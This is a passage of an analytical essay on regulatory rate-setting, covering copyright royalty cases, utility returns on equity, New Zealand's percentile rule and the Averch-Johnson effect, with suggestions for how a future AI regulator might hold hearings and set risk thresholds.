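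In August 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the royalty judges because they had chosen the uncapped structure after the hearing, which gave the services no fair chance to present evidence against it. The court also wanted the judges to explain better why they had refused to use an earlier settlement as a benchmark, and what authority they had to redefine revenue from bundles after their initial decision. In 2023, after the five years had ended, the judges kept the 15.1 percent and restored the caps.

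An AI agency could make the same mistake if it heard evidence on a yearly limit for each model and then adopted a limit on each developer. Even if every fact it used came from the hearing, nobody would have tested the rule itself. The agency could avoid this by publishing the draft limit, and how it calculated it, while the parties can still respond.

### The rates for 2026 and 2028

Parties now settle many webcasting rates. In the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2026), the judges adopted a deal between SoundExchange and the National Association of Broadcasters. Commercial radio stations that stream their programs will pay 0.28 cents per play in 2026, rising to 0.32 cents in 2030. No participant objected, so the law required the judges to accept the deal unless it was unlawful. They called their role "principally a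 ministerial function".

SoundExchange and Sirius XM, which owns Pandora, litigated the commercial rates for the same years. The case opened in January 2024. According to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Public Notice and Order 58 Regarding Issuance of Initial Determination* (2025), the government shutdown in fall 2025 left the judges too little time to finish deliberating, and a new interim chief judge then had to study the record. The judges scheduled a second round of closing arguments for February 13, 2026, six weeks after the new rate period began.

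The schedule for that day also shows how unequal the parties can be. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Public Order 60 Scheduling Supplemental Closing Arguments and Setting Forth Hearing Procedures* (2026) gave SoundExchange and Sirius XM up to 92 minutes each on commercial rates. George Johnson, a songwriter who participates as Geo Music, asked for an hour and got 25 minutes.

Johnson had helped raise songwriters' royalties in an earlier proceeding. Publishers and record companies had agreed to keep the royalty at 9.1 cents for each song on a CD, vinyl record or download. The largest publishers belong to the same corporate groups as the largest record companies, which gave those publishers less reason to bargain hard. Johnson objected, other songwriters supported him in comments, and in 2022 the judges refused to adopt the deal. The parties then proposed 12 cents with annual increases for inflation.

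The streaming royalty case for 2028 to 2032 opened in January 2026, and the parties filed their proposals on October 5. Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to* (2026) lists them. The songwriters' share of revenue is 15.3 percent in 2026 and will be 15.35 percent in 2027. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 2027 terms, while Amazon wants to pay 13.4 percent. Publishers and songwriters want whichever is greatest: 20 percent of revenue, 40 percent of what services pay record companies, $2.40 a month per subscriber, or 0.4 cents per play.

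In the previous round, the publishers also opened at 20 percent, and Spotify and Pandora opened at 10.5 percent. The two sides settled on 15.1 percent for 2023, rising to 15.35 percent. They may have split the difference, since the midpoint of the opening offers was 15.25 percent. They may instead have bargained around 15.1 percent because it was the last rate the judges had chosen in the disputed earlier case.

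### Deals made in the shadow of a rate

The two explanations are hard to separate because a statutory rate influences the private deals that judges might use as evidence. Suppose the rate is 0.20 cents per play. A service won't usually agree to pay more, since it can take the statutory license, and a record company has little reason to accept less. Their contracts will cluster around 0.20 cents whether the unregulated price would have been 0.15 cents or 0.30 cents. If the judges then use those contracts as a benchmark, they will arrive at about the same rate they set before, which is known as the circularity problem.

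In a 1998 ruling, before the Copyright Royalty Board existed, regulators doubted that a deal could show fair market value when the licensor "has no choice but to license". The Board quoted that ruling in 2007. The Federal Register's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2021) again bases the rates for 2021 to 2025 on a hypothetical market without statutory licenses. Congress took a similar view of the 2009 settlements and barred the Board's judges from using them as evidence in later cases unless the parties agreed.

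Contracts outside the licensing system avoid circularity but can have other faults. The on-demand deals, for example, reflect the record companies' market power. In the current streaming case, publishers point to the same deals, which cover a different right, because record companies "get to negotiate their deals in a free market", in the words of David Israelite, president of the publishers' trade association. The services would rather start from the last settlement, which was shaped by the old rate.

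Deals made under a statutory rate can still provide some information. Merlin accepted a lower rate from Pandora in return for more plays, which showed that record companies would compete for airtime. The statutory rate alone could not have shown this. The judges gave weight to that deal when they set the 2016 rates for free, ad-supported services.

Developers' current practice would give an AI agency weaker evidence for a benchmark than a music contract does. An agency using this benchmark would estimate the risk of models already on the market and call that level acceptable because companies release them and the public uses them. A record company negotiates over its own property, but most people whom a serious AI accident could harm have never negotiated with a developer, and many don't use its products. Developers also chose their current practices under competitive pressure, so the level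 of risk may be higher than even they would choose if their rivals had to follow the same rule.

Once the agency sets a limit, that limit also shapes the evidence later used to defend it. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, developers have little reason to file estimates far below it, even if they could cheaply reach 1 in 100,000. At the next review, they could point to the filings near 1 in 10,000 as proof that the limit matches good practice.

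Current practice is more useful as evidence of what developers can achieve. If one company sells a model with a safeguard that blocks nine-tenths of the attacks that succeed against other models, its rivals will have trouble arguing that such a safeguard is impractical. The agency would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. It could look at limits in aviation or nuclear power, but it would need to adjust them, much as the judges adjusted on-demand royalties for the value of choosing a song.

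### When one side is outspent

Royalty hearings test evidence fairly well because both sides have enough at stake to contest it. In an electricity case, the utility may have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, while each household might save a few dollars a month, too little to justify hiring an economist. Customers also usually pay the reasonable cost of the utility's lawyers and experts through their rates.

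Many states responded by creating consumer advocates, public offices with lawyers and experts who represent households before the commission. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) compared commission decisions on investor-owned utilities in states with and without such an office. Commissions in states with an advocate allowed lower returns on equity and set rates that favored households more.

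A small cut in the return on equity can save customers many times what an advocate costs. The invented utility from the first section has $4 billion of equity, so a cut of a tenth of a percentage point saves its customers $4 million a year.

Legislatures did not create these offices at random, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. A state where voters were angry about electricity prices might have created an advocate and also appointed tougher commissioners. A lower return also helps customers only up to a point, because the utility still has to attract investors. But the results are what one would expect if commissions had been hearing one side's evidence more fully than the other's.

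Some states also pay private groups to take part, a practice called intervenor funding. In California, a group that represents customers and would otherwise face financial hardship can claim its lawyers' and experts' fees at market rates. The commission must first find that the group made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The utility pays the award and recovers it from customers. TURN, the consumer advocate that fought the risk tolerance proposals, has long relied on these payments.

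The money comes after the decision, however, so a new group has to find another way to pay its experts until then. A group that expects the commission to judge its usefulness may also avoid arguments the commission is likely to dislike. An AI agency could reduce both problems by paying part of the cost in advance and having a separate office decide the awards.

### Who would oppose an AI developer

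No existing organization opposes AI developers the way SoundExchange opposes Pandora. A rival developer would come closest in technical knowledge. OpenAI's researchers could probably find weaknesses in Anthropic's risk estimate that a government auditor would miss, and they would have a commercial reason to look. They would need access to the full estimate, the test records and perhaps the model itself. A protective order could keep trade secrets from the rival by limiting access to its outside lawyers and independent experts, but that would exclude the employees who know most about how such models work.

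Rivals also share an interest in a loose limit. A developer might challenge a competitor's estimate, but its own next model would have to meet the same standard. It would therefore be a better critic of whether a particular model meets the limit than of where the limit should be. Rivals might even learn not to challenge each other's estimates. The 9.1-cent deal is a warning, since the two sides had overlapping owners and a songwriter outside the deal had to stop it. An AI agency should have the power to reject a settlement among developers even when none of them objects.

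A government institute would be less exposed to this problem. The UK AI Security Institute already tests frontier models and could present its results as a party. It would need a legal right to test models before release, including versions without the usual safeguards. Its independence would depend on who controls it, since a government that wants to attract AI companies might press its institute to be lenient. The agency should also separate the staff who argue a case from those who advise the people deciding it, as many utility commissions do.

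Civil society groups would be freer to say that the limit itself is too loose. They could represent people who face the risk but gain little from the product. With funding, they could hire specialists, buy computing time and run their own tests, rather than mostly commenting on what developers chose to publish. Some of their experts would need security clearances to see evidence about biological or cyber weapons. The agency could collect a fee from developers and distribute it to the groups, so that none depends on the goodwill of the company it is challenging.

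A permanent public advocate, modeled on those in electricity regulation, seems best suited to lead the case against a developer. It would carry experience from one proceeding to the next, which a new group assembled for each hearing could not. The developer's rivals and civil society groups could add technical criticism and arguments that a public office might avoid. This is an inference from rate cases, and it assumes that the advocate could pay enough to hire people whom developers also want.

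### The cost in time and secrecy

Contested hearings are slow and expensive. In the main hearing for the 2016 webcasting rates, which ran from April 27 to June 3, 2015, the judges heard 47 witnesses, 16 of them experts, and admitted more than 12,000 pages of exhibits. The two sides had been preparing for months. Court challenges can add years. Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations* reports that the appeals court threw out the Board's division of cable television royalties for 2014 to 2017, which had been announced only in June 2024.

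A two-year case is tolerable for a royalty that lasts five years, and services can make back payments if the decision comes late. But a developer may release several models in two years, and the harm from a catastrophe could not be reversed afterward. The agency could hold a full hearing every few years on the limit and the method for estimating risk. For each new model, it could give opponents a few weeks to argue that the developer had applied the method wrongly. If the full hearing ran late, the previous limit would stay in force, and the agency would have emergency powers for dangers that could not wait.

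Evidence would also become outdated during a long case. When the royalty judges gained a new chief in late 2025, they reopened the arguments but allowed no new evidence or testimony. That rule protects parties from surprises, but in an AI case it could force the agency to base its decision on tests of models that developers had already replaced. The agency could let parties add major new findings up to a fixed date and give the others time to reply.

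Secrecy is harder to manage in a hearing on AI risk than in one on music royalties. The royalty judges publish confidential filings with the sensitive parts redacted, usually prices and contract terms. But a full account of why a model could help someone make a weapon might also help that person make it. The agency would have to close parts of the hearing, and the public would see the limit without some of the strongest evidence for or against it. Cleared experts for the opposing side could still challenge the evidence in the closed sessions. The agency could also publish a summary that both sides had reviewed, and note where they disagreed about what the secret evidence showed.

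## Choosing a number when experts disagree

A hearing can expose weak evidence, but it usually leaves several defensible figures for the agency to choose from. Utility commissions face this choice whenever they set the return on equity, the yearly profit they allow on shareholders' money. They try to match it to the cost of equity, the return investors would demand before buying the company's shares, but nobody can observe that figure. RMI, an energy think tank, warns that people often confuse the return on equity with the cost of equity.

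For a utility with a $10 billion rate base, half of it funded by shareholders, each percentage point of return on equity costs customers $50 million a year, plus the income tax on that return.

### Why honest experts differ by several points

Experts in American electricity cases most often use the capital asset pricing model (CAPM):

**cost of equity = riskless rate + beta × market risk premium**

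The riskless rate is the yield on a government bond. The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from the stock market as a whole. Beta measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market, and for utilities it is usually below 1.

Every input involves a choice. In January 2018, an expert could have used the average Treasury yield of the previous two years or a forecast for the next two. The market risk premium depended on how many years of returns the expert averaged. Many data vendors also move beta a third of the way toward 1, because extreme betas tend to drift back over time, though some economists doubt that this happens for utilities. For a utility with a measured beta of 0.6, two experts could have reached these results:

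| Input | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Riskless rate | 2.09% (past two years) | 2.97% (forecast) |
| Beta | 0.60 (as measured) | 0.73 (adjusted) |
| Market risk premium | 5.2% (25-year average) | 7.3% (75-year average) |
| **Cost of equity** | **5.2%** | **8.3%** |

The 3.1-point gap comes to $155 million a year for the utility above, and neither expert did anything unusual. A five-year average would have put the market risk premium at 14.8 percent.

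The discounted cash flow method infers the cost of equity from the share price. If dividends grow at a steady rate, the cost of equity is next year's dividend divided by the share price, plus the growth rate. A $50 share that will pay $2 next year implies a cost of 8 percent if dividends grow by 4 percent a year, and 10 percent if they grow by 6 percent. The share price is public, but the growth rate is a forecast covering decades.

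*Regulated equity returns* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) lists two other common methods. One adds a premium, estimated from past data, to a riskless rate. The other is based on what companies with similar risks earn. If those companies are also utilities, commissions can end up copying one another.

British regulators face the same problem. Oxera's *Response to the UKRN cost of capital consultation* (2026) acknowledges that the capital asset pricing model can produce a wide range of plausible estimates and recommends using evidence from bond markets to choose a point within that range.

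### What American commissions chose

*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) examines more than 3,500 electricity and gas rate cases from 1980 to 2022. On average, electric companies asked for a return on equity of 13.2 percent and got 12.3 percent. For debt, whose cost is mostly on record, they asked for 7.43 percent and got 7.38 percent.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compared the returns that commissions approved with several benchmarks to find out whether they were too high. The first benchmarks used CAPM with low, central and high assumptions. Another kept the gap between the return and bond yields at its January 1995 level. A third used a Vermont rule that moves the return by half of any change in Treasury yields. The last was the return that British regulators allowed.

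| Benchmark | Excess in 2010 (points) | Excess in 2018 | Excess in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPM, low assumptions | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| CAPM, central assumptions | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| CAPM, high assumptions | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Corporate bonds with the utility's credit rating | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Treasury bonds | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Vermont's rule | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| British returns | −0.6 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

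Estimates based on the capital asset pricing model (CAPM) put the excess at roughly one to five points over the past three decades. Vermont's rule shows almost none in recent years, but that is weak evidence that returns were right. American commissions have moved returns by about half the change in Treasury yields, so the rule mostly reproduces what they already do. The high CAPM assumptions imply that commissions underpaid shareholders by almost five points in 1982, which is hard to reconcile with how much utilities kept investing. Utilities also don't seem to have become riskier, since the typical electric company has about the same credit rating as in the 1990s. The size of the excess remains uncertain, and the bond comparisons depend on 1995 having been a normal year.

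Commissions also approved whole-number returns surprisingly often. If the evidence supports 9.6 percent, rounding up to 10 costs the example utility's customers $20 million a year. Rode and Fischbeck suggested that commissions might be reluctant to go below 10 percent. The company's request may be another anchor, because the company files first and everyone else responds to its figure. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis did not test this directly, but they recommend that commissions publish their own estimate before the company argues for one.

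Approved returns rose faster after an increase in Treasury yields than they fell after a decrease. In the long run, a one-point change in either direction moved them by about half a point. The statistical method assumes that increases and decreases have equally large long-run effects, so the difference in speed can't by itself explain an excess that lasts for decades.

Part of the delay may come from companies that put off filing a new case after their costs had fallen. The excess was about 0.14 points larger for each extra year that rates stayed in force. But yields fell for most of the period, so delays could have widened the gap even if companies weren't delaying on purpose.

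Commissions approved returns about 0.3 percentage points lower in fully litigated cases than in settled ones, a difference that would save the example utility's customers $15 million a year. Litigation may not explain the whole difference, since settled cases may differ in other ways. There was also weaker evidence that commissions approved higher returns when wholesale energy was cheap and customers were less likely to notice.

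The results also fit the Averch-Johnson effect. In the 2025 paper, each additional percentage point of return was associated with 3 to 4 percent more capital. The journal version, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's *Rate of return regulation revisited* (2026), gives 2 to 4 percent.

They estimate that excess returns cost customers about $7 billion a year, with a range from $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion in 2019 dollars. More than $6 billion of the central estimate comes from paying too much on existing capital, and the rest from the additional capital. For comparison, investor-owned utilities sold $204 billion of electricity in 2019. Most of the excess is a transfer from customers to shareholders, so the loss to society is probably smaller.

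Rode and Fischbeck had found a similar pattern in 1,596 electricity cases from 1980 to 2018. Approved returns averaged 5.1 points above the riskless rate. Shareholders should earn something for taking risk, so not all of this gap is excess, but it kept growing, and CAPM could not explain why. The two studies used the same commercial database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Ellis (2025), in *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital*, argues that regulators should set allowed returns equal to the cost of capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that Ellis found an excess of similar size using a different method, comparing utilities' stock market value with the book value of their assets.

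Utilities and their advisers reply that setting a return too low does more harm than setting it too high. Grayburn and Haug, in *European regulators WACC decisions risk undermining investment*, warn that poorly set returns can raise financing costs or reduce investment, which eventually leads to higher bills or worse service. Rode and Fischbeck partly concede the point, acknowledging that American utilities did attract the capital they needed and might not have done so at lower returns.

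This is a reasonable argument for going somewhat above the best estimate, but it doesn't tell a commission how far. American commissions tend not to separate any such margin from their overall judgment, so customers can't see what they are paying for it.

### New Zealand's percentile rule

New Zealand's Commerce Commission sets the margin openly. It estimates a company's weighted average cost of capital (WACC), which combines the costs of debt and equity. It treats the uncertainty around that estimate as a bell curve and then chooses a percentile. The consultancy Sapere explains that the chance of setting the return too low is about 25 percent at the 75th percentile and 33 percent at the 67th.

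For electricity prices from April 2025, the Commerce Commission's *Cost of capital determination EDB DPP4 and Transpower RCP4* (2024) gives a midpoint cost of capital of 6.68 percent and a 65th percentile of 7.10 percent. On a $10 billion rate base, using the higher figure would cost customers $42 million a year, so they would know the price of the protection even if they disagreed about whether it was worth buying.

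The High Court of New Zealand's *First Gas Ltd v Commerce Commission* (2026) describes how the percentile changed:

| Year | Electricity | Gas | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 75th | 75th | Too little investment would hurt consumers more than high prices |
| 2014 | 67th | 67th | New modeling, after a court criticized the lack of evidence |
| 2016 | 67th | 67th | No convincing new evidence, and a wish to keep investors' confidence |
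| 2023 | 65th | 50th | Other incentives for reliable electricity, and no sound estimate of what gas outages cost |
| 2026 | 65th | 65th | The court found no compelling new evidence for treating gas differently |

The modeling came from Oxera's *Review of the ‘75th percentile’ approach* (2014). Oxera assumed that if the allowed return fell short of the true cost of capital by more than a trigger amount, companies would invest too little and the network would fail. It focused on triggers of half a percentage point and one percentage point, and on a failure cost of NZ$1 billion a year. It recommended roughly the 60th to 70th percentile. The Commerce Commission's *Regulatory Amendments* (2014) announced the 67th, near the middle of a slightly wider range that ended at the 75th.

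For the 2023 review, CEPA updated the failure cost to NZ$1.9 billion. The Commerce Commission's *Cost of capital topic paper* (2023) gives the standard error, which measures the width of the bell curve, as 1.01 points before that review. If a shortfall of half a point or more triggers a failure, the chance of one is about 31 percent at the midpoint and 23 percent at the 60th percentile. Multiplying the difference by NZ$1.9 billion gives a benefit of about NZ$160 million a year, which matches CEPA's figure. The higher prices would cost consumers about NZ$50 million.

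A 31 percent chance of network failure at the midpoint is hard to believe, so the margin may be a worse bargain than it looks. Regulators in Britain and Australia have been moving toward the midpoint and protecting reliability with quality standards and performance incentives instead. The result also depends heavily on how large a shortfall makes companies cut investment, which nobody has measured. CEPA found that each step up in percentile was worth NZ$19 million a year if companies cut investment at the slightest shortfall, but only NZ$2 million if they waited for a shortfall of two points. A step costs consumers about NZ$5 million, so the margin could be worth much more than it costs or much less.

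Experts hired by the parties in 2014 disagreed even more widely. Consultants for large electricity users opposed going above the midpoint. Sapere, working for the utility Vector, favored the 80th percentile. Frontier Economics, working for the national grid company, calculated the 99th when it counted everyone's welfare equally. On that basis, high prices look nearly harmless because a payment from customers to shareholders cancels out. When Frontier counted only consumers' gains and losses, its answer fell to the 87th.

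In 2023 the parties were still arguing about the cost of underinvestment. ENA, the electricity networks' association, asked for the 75th percentile because blackouts cost a country more when more of its economy runs on electricity. The commission agreed that failures had become more costly but still lowered the percentile to the 65th, partly because it now had a separate incentive scheme for reliability and had held companies to account for breaching quality standards. ENA's *WACC 65th percentile call surprises* (2023) warned that the draft decision could severely limit investment in electrification.

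A group of major gas users told the commission that they would rather risk outages than pay higher prices. Their view is useful evidence about the size of the margin, since they would suffer the outages themselves. But the court could not tell whether the 50th or the 65th percentile would be better for consumers. It chose the 65th because companies had invested for more than a decade under equal treatment. The court said the midpoint would have been the right place to start if the commission had been setting the number for the first time.

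### How large the margin should be

A formula connects the percentile to the costs of being wrong. Suppose each point by which the return falls below the true cost of capital costs society *k* times as much as each point by which it exceeds it. Let *F* be the probability that the true cost of capital is below the chosen return.

Now raise the return by a tiny amount. With probability 1 − *F*, the return was too low, and the increase saves *k* units of loss. With probability *F*, it was already high enough, and the increase adds one unit. Raising it further is worthwhile as long as *k*(1 − *F*) is greater than *F*. The best choice is where the two are equal:

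***F* = *k* / (*k* + 1)**

If both errors cost the same, *k* is 1 and the regulator should choose the 50th percentile. If setting the return too low is twice as costly as setting it too high, it should choose the 67th percentile, and if three times as costly, the 75th. New Zealand's commission did not use this formula, but it helps in interpreting the decisions. A regulator would move from the 75th percentile to the 67th if it lowered its estimate of the cost of underinvestment from three times the cost of overcharging to twice. Frontier's 99th percentile would require underinvestment to be 99 times as costly as overcharging.

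The formula assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the error. Oxera's model breaks this assumption because a shortfall has no effect until it reaches the trigger, and then the whole network fails. In such a case, the regulator has to calculate the expected loss at each candidate return and choose the return with the lowest expected loss.

### Using the rule for AI

An AI agency could use the same reasoning, although nobody appears to have tried it. Suppose the agency wants to set the score on a cyberattack test above which a developer must add safeguards. After hearing the experts, it estimates that models become dangerous at a score of 60 out of 100, with a standard error of 10. Letting dangerous models through because the cutoff is too high is worse than burdening harmless ones because it is too low. The agency should therefore set the cutoff below 60, at the percentile 1/(*k* + 1)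 of its estimate, where *k* is how many times worse the first error is.

| Cost of a cutoff one point too high, relative to one point too low | Percentile | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 60 |
| 3 times | 25th | 53 |
| 9 times | 10th | 47 |
| 99 times | 1st | 37 |

A developer who thinks the ratio is 3 and a critic who thinks it is 99 could accept the same test results and still choose cutoffs 16 points apart. More testing would narrow the range around 60 and bring their cutoffs closer together, but it would not show which ratio is right.

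Both sides of the ratio are hard to estimate. Excess caution delays useful products and may send customers to a less careful developer in another country. Excess risk could lead to anything from a repair bill to a catastrophe. New Zealand's commission at least had studies of what blackouts cost. An AI agency would have little comparable data for the worst harms, so it should expect its hired experts to disagree at least as much as the commission's did.

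The agency would also have to decide whose losses count. If it includes a developer's lost profits among the costs of caution, the ratio falls and the cutoff rises. Frontier's two answers suggest this choice can matter a good deal. The legislature should probably make the choice, because economists cannot settle a question of fairness.

Averages matter more when the agency has to approve or reject a single model. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 1,000. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model passes if the agency uses the median and fails if it uses the average. If the agency trusts all ten experts equally and wants to limit expected harm, it should use the average. One expert can then decide the outcome, so the agency should examine that expert's reasoning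 especially closely rather than discard the estimate as an outlier.

The estimates may also already include some safety margins. A developer might err on the side of caution by assuming unusually skilled attackers, the agency's staff might pick a pessimistic baseline, and the agency might then choose a cautious percentile as well. The result could be far stricter than anyone intended. Separating the best estimate from the margin, as New Zealand does, guards against this if the best estimate is unbiased.

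### What to put in the written decision

The agency should publish its own central estimate before the developers file theirs, so that their figures don't become the starting point. In its final decision, it should then list each party's estimate and the assumptions that cause most of the disagreement. In the CAPM example, this list would show that the market risk premium caused more of the disagreement than the riskless rate. A decision on an AI risk threshold could likewise show how much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about the number of likely attackers or the strength of a safeguard.

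The regulator should also state the range of uncertainty and who calculated it. Under a cautious rule, a developer gains if the range looks narrower than it is. New Zealand's utilities have the opposite incentive, because a wider range gives them a higher return.

The agency should explain the ratio of costs separately, including whose losses it counted and what the limit would be under other plausible ratios. If it can't defend a single ratio, it can publish the range it considered and explain its choice within that range. It should also disclose any rounding. A limit of 1 in 10,000 may be easier to remember than 1 in 14,000, but it allows 40 percent more risk.

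Finally, the agency should state what evidence would lead it to choose a different number. New Zealand's commission said in 2016 that it would look at whether the margin had benefited consumers, but when the time came it had no good data on gas. An AI agency could name the measurements it lacks in its first decision and require developers to start collecting them.

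## Checking what the number rewards

A firm that has to meet a number will look for the cheapest way to meet it, which may not be what the agency intended. In 1962, for example, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that a limit on a utility's profit could lead it to spend too much on equipment, at its customers' expense.

### The Averch-Johnson effect

Suppose a utility needs more capacity in one part of its network. It can buy a $100 million asset that costs $8 million a year to finance, and the commission will let it collect a return of $10 million a year from customers. Or it can pay another company $6 million a year to provide the same capacity and charge customers exactly that amount. Leaving aside depreciation and running costs, the utility makes $2 million a year from the asset and nothing from the contract. It therefore prefers the asset, although the contract would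 save customers $4 million a year.

In Averch and Johnson's model, a utility chooses how much capital *K* and labor *L* to use. Each dollar of capital costs *r* a year and each unit of labor costs *w*. The utility maximizes

**profit = revenue − *wL* − *rK***

but the regulator limits what it can earn on its capital:

**(revenue − *wL*) / *K* ≤ *s***

The allowed return *s* is higher than *r*. To solve the problem, multiply the limit by *K*, bring everything to one side and subtract λ times the result from profit:

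**revenue − *wL* − *rK* − λ(revenue − *wL* − *sK*)**

The multiplier λ measures how much the utility would gain from a slightly looser limit, and lies between 0 and 1 when the limit binds. Setting the derivative for labor to zero shows that the utility hires until the last unit of labor brings in *w*, as an unregulated firm would. The derivative for capital gives a different answer:

**marginal revenue product of capital = *r* − λ(*s* − *r*) / (1 − λ)**

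The marginal revenue product is the extra revenue from one more dollar of capital. An unregulated firm stops investing when this falls to *r*. The regulated utility invests past that point, because each extra dollar of capital raises the profit it may keep by *s* − *r*. It therefore uses more capital and less labor than the cheapest way of producing the same output would require. With *r* at 8 percent, *s* at 10 percent and λ at 0.5, it keeps investing until another $100 million of capital brings in only $6 million a year in extra revenue.

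It seems to follow that a commission could reduce the waste by lowering *s* toward *r*. In the model, that makes the waste worse, as the lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect* explain. Take an invented utility whose yearly profit, once it has hired the right amount of labor, is 60*K* − 3*K*² in millions of dollars, with *K* in billions and *r* at 8 percent:

| Allowed return | Capital | Profit after financing costs | Yearly revenue from the last $100 million of capital |
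|---|---|---|---|
| 11 percent or more | $10.0 billion | $300 million | $8 million |
| 10 percent | $13.3 billion | $267 million | $6 million |
| 9 percent | $16.7 billion | $167 million | $4 million |

A limit of 11 percent has no effect. Under a lower limit, the utility adds capital until the profit it can make falls to the amount it may keep. If *s* equals *r*, the utility makes no profit no matter what it does, so it has no reason to choose an efficient mix.

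The notes also correct the common claims that a regulated utility must produce more than an unregulated monopoly and must use more capital per worker. The model shows only that the utility could produce its own output more cheaply.

Commissions have some defenses. They can audit investments, and a utility that overspends between rate cases has to wait until the next one for higher prices. They can also pay utilities to choose the cheaper option. In *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector*, Brown and Sappington (2023) describe a New York program that gives utilities 30 percent of the savings from alternatives to new network equipment. In the example above, 30 percent of the $4 million saving is $1.2 million, still less than the $2 million the utility would make from the asset. The commission would have to offer more than half the saving to make the alternative more profitable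 for the utility.

### What the evidence supports

Early tests gave mixed results. Spann and Courville both found signs of the effect in American electricity in the 1970s, while Boyes did not. Petersen's *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975) found that lower allowed returns were associated with higher costs and a larger share of spending going to capital, as the model predicts. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that higher returns are associated with more capital, which fits the popular version of the theory better than the original model. Law's 2014 review of the research found little support for the effect.

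Early researchers had few good comparisons between utilities under different rules. That changed in the late 1990s, when many states opened power generation to competition and utilities sold or transferred hundreds of plants to unregulated companies. Yozwiak (2025), in *Gold-Plate or Glint*, followed 800 fossil-fuel plants from 1990 to 2010, including 273 that left rate regulation. Those 273 were on average 9.1 percent smaller by the end than similar plants that stayed regulated, a difference of 47 megawatts for an average plant of 522 megawatts. Yozwiak estimates that the change avoided about $25 billion of investment, with a range from $9 billion to $41 billion.

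The smaller, unregulated plants used fuel about as efficiently as the regulated ones, though they ran for fewer hours. Yozwiak had to infer investment from plant size because unregulated owners don't report their spending. Competition also changes more than the return on capital, so the study supports the claim that regulation increased investment more strongly than it supports Averch and Johnson's explanation of why.

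Yozwiak also cites a study by Cicala, which found that utilities in states with competitive generation invested more in power lines. The lines still earned a regulated return, while the power plants no longer did.

Rules meant to stop utilities from building useless power plants can also encourage them to keep obsolete ones. If a commission might stop paying a return on an idle plant, its owner has a reason to keep running it. Marginal Revolution's *Regulated Markets Are Slow to Handle Change* (2026) discusses research by Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant on these rules.

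### Pollution controls in 19 states

*Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie, 2010) found a similar preference for capital in a program to reduce smog. The program covered large sources of nitrogen oxides, mainly power plants, in 19 eastern states, 12 of which had passed laws opening their electricity industries to competition. A coal plant could install controls, buy permits from plants that had cut their emissions, or run less in the smog season. The most capital-intensive control could remove up to 90 percent of a unit's nitrogen oxides, but major retrofits could cost more than $50 million per unit.

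Regulated utilities could usually recover their capital spending from customers and earn a return on it. Unregulated plants had to earn it back by selling electricity at market prices. Fowlie found that the unregulated plants were less likely to choose the more capital-intensive options.

An earlier version, *Emissions Trading, Electricity Industry Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (2005), estimates the difference using two models. In Fowlie's main model, a 1 percent increase in the capital cost of the most effective control reduced the chance that a plant would install it by about 6 percent in regulated markets and 11 percent in competitive ones. In a simpler model, the reductions were 0.7 and 1.5 percent. Owners in competitive markets were roughly twice as sensitive to capital costs in both models, but the main model's estimates were much larger for both groups.

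The results don't isolate the Averch-Johnson effect. Many unregulated plants had low credit ratings and would have struggled to borrow for a large retrofit. Regulated utilities might also have preferred controls because they were confident of recovering the cost, even without an unusually high return.

The program also treated every ton of pollution alike, although a ton did more harm in some states than in others. Smog tended to be worse in the states with competitive markets, where plants were less likely to install the best controls. As a result, a larger share of the permitted pollution came from places where it did more harm. Fowlie cites an estimate that moving 11 tons of emissions a day from North Carolina to Maryland for ten days could cause about one death. For comparison, the most effective control removed about 12 tons a day from an average unit. The program could meet its total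 limit and still leave too much pollution where it did the most damage.

### When savings come from worse service

Incentive regulation can create the opposite problem from Averch and Johnson's. Between resets, a price cap does not change with the utility's own costs, so the utility keeps what it saves. It can save by working more efficiently, but also by trimming fewer trees or sending out fewer repair crews.

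American utilities under incentive regulation had longer power cuts between 1993 and 1999, according to a 2010 study by Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka that Brown and Sappington summarize. Service did not deteriorate this way where the incentive plan included financial penalties for poor quality.

*The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, a student paper by Malla, covers 62 American utilities from 1998 to 2011. Customers of utilities with quality standards backed by penalties or rewards lost power for an average of 108 minutes a year, compared with 144 minutes elsewhere. But after allowing for differences such as customer density and underground lines, Malla estimated that the standards reduced outage time by just under 4 percent, so most of the gap seems to have had other causes.

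Malla's figures exclude major storms, which makes utilities in different climates easier to compare. A standard based on the same measure would give a utility little credit for preparing for the worst days of the year. It would also exclude interruptions shorter than five minutes.

Quality doesn't always suffer under incentive regulation. Joskow reports that British customers had fewer and shorter power cuts after the government privatized the electricity companies in 1990 and put them under price caps. The price caps may not have caused this improvement, because privatization and other reforms happened at the same time. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) found mixed results for American telephone companies between 1991 and 2002. Under incentive regulation, they installed new lines faster and had fewer reports of trouble, but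 they missed more installation appointments and took longer to fix faults. An agency that checked only the first two measures would have seen only improvement.

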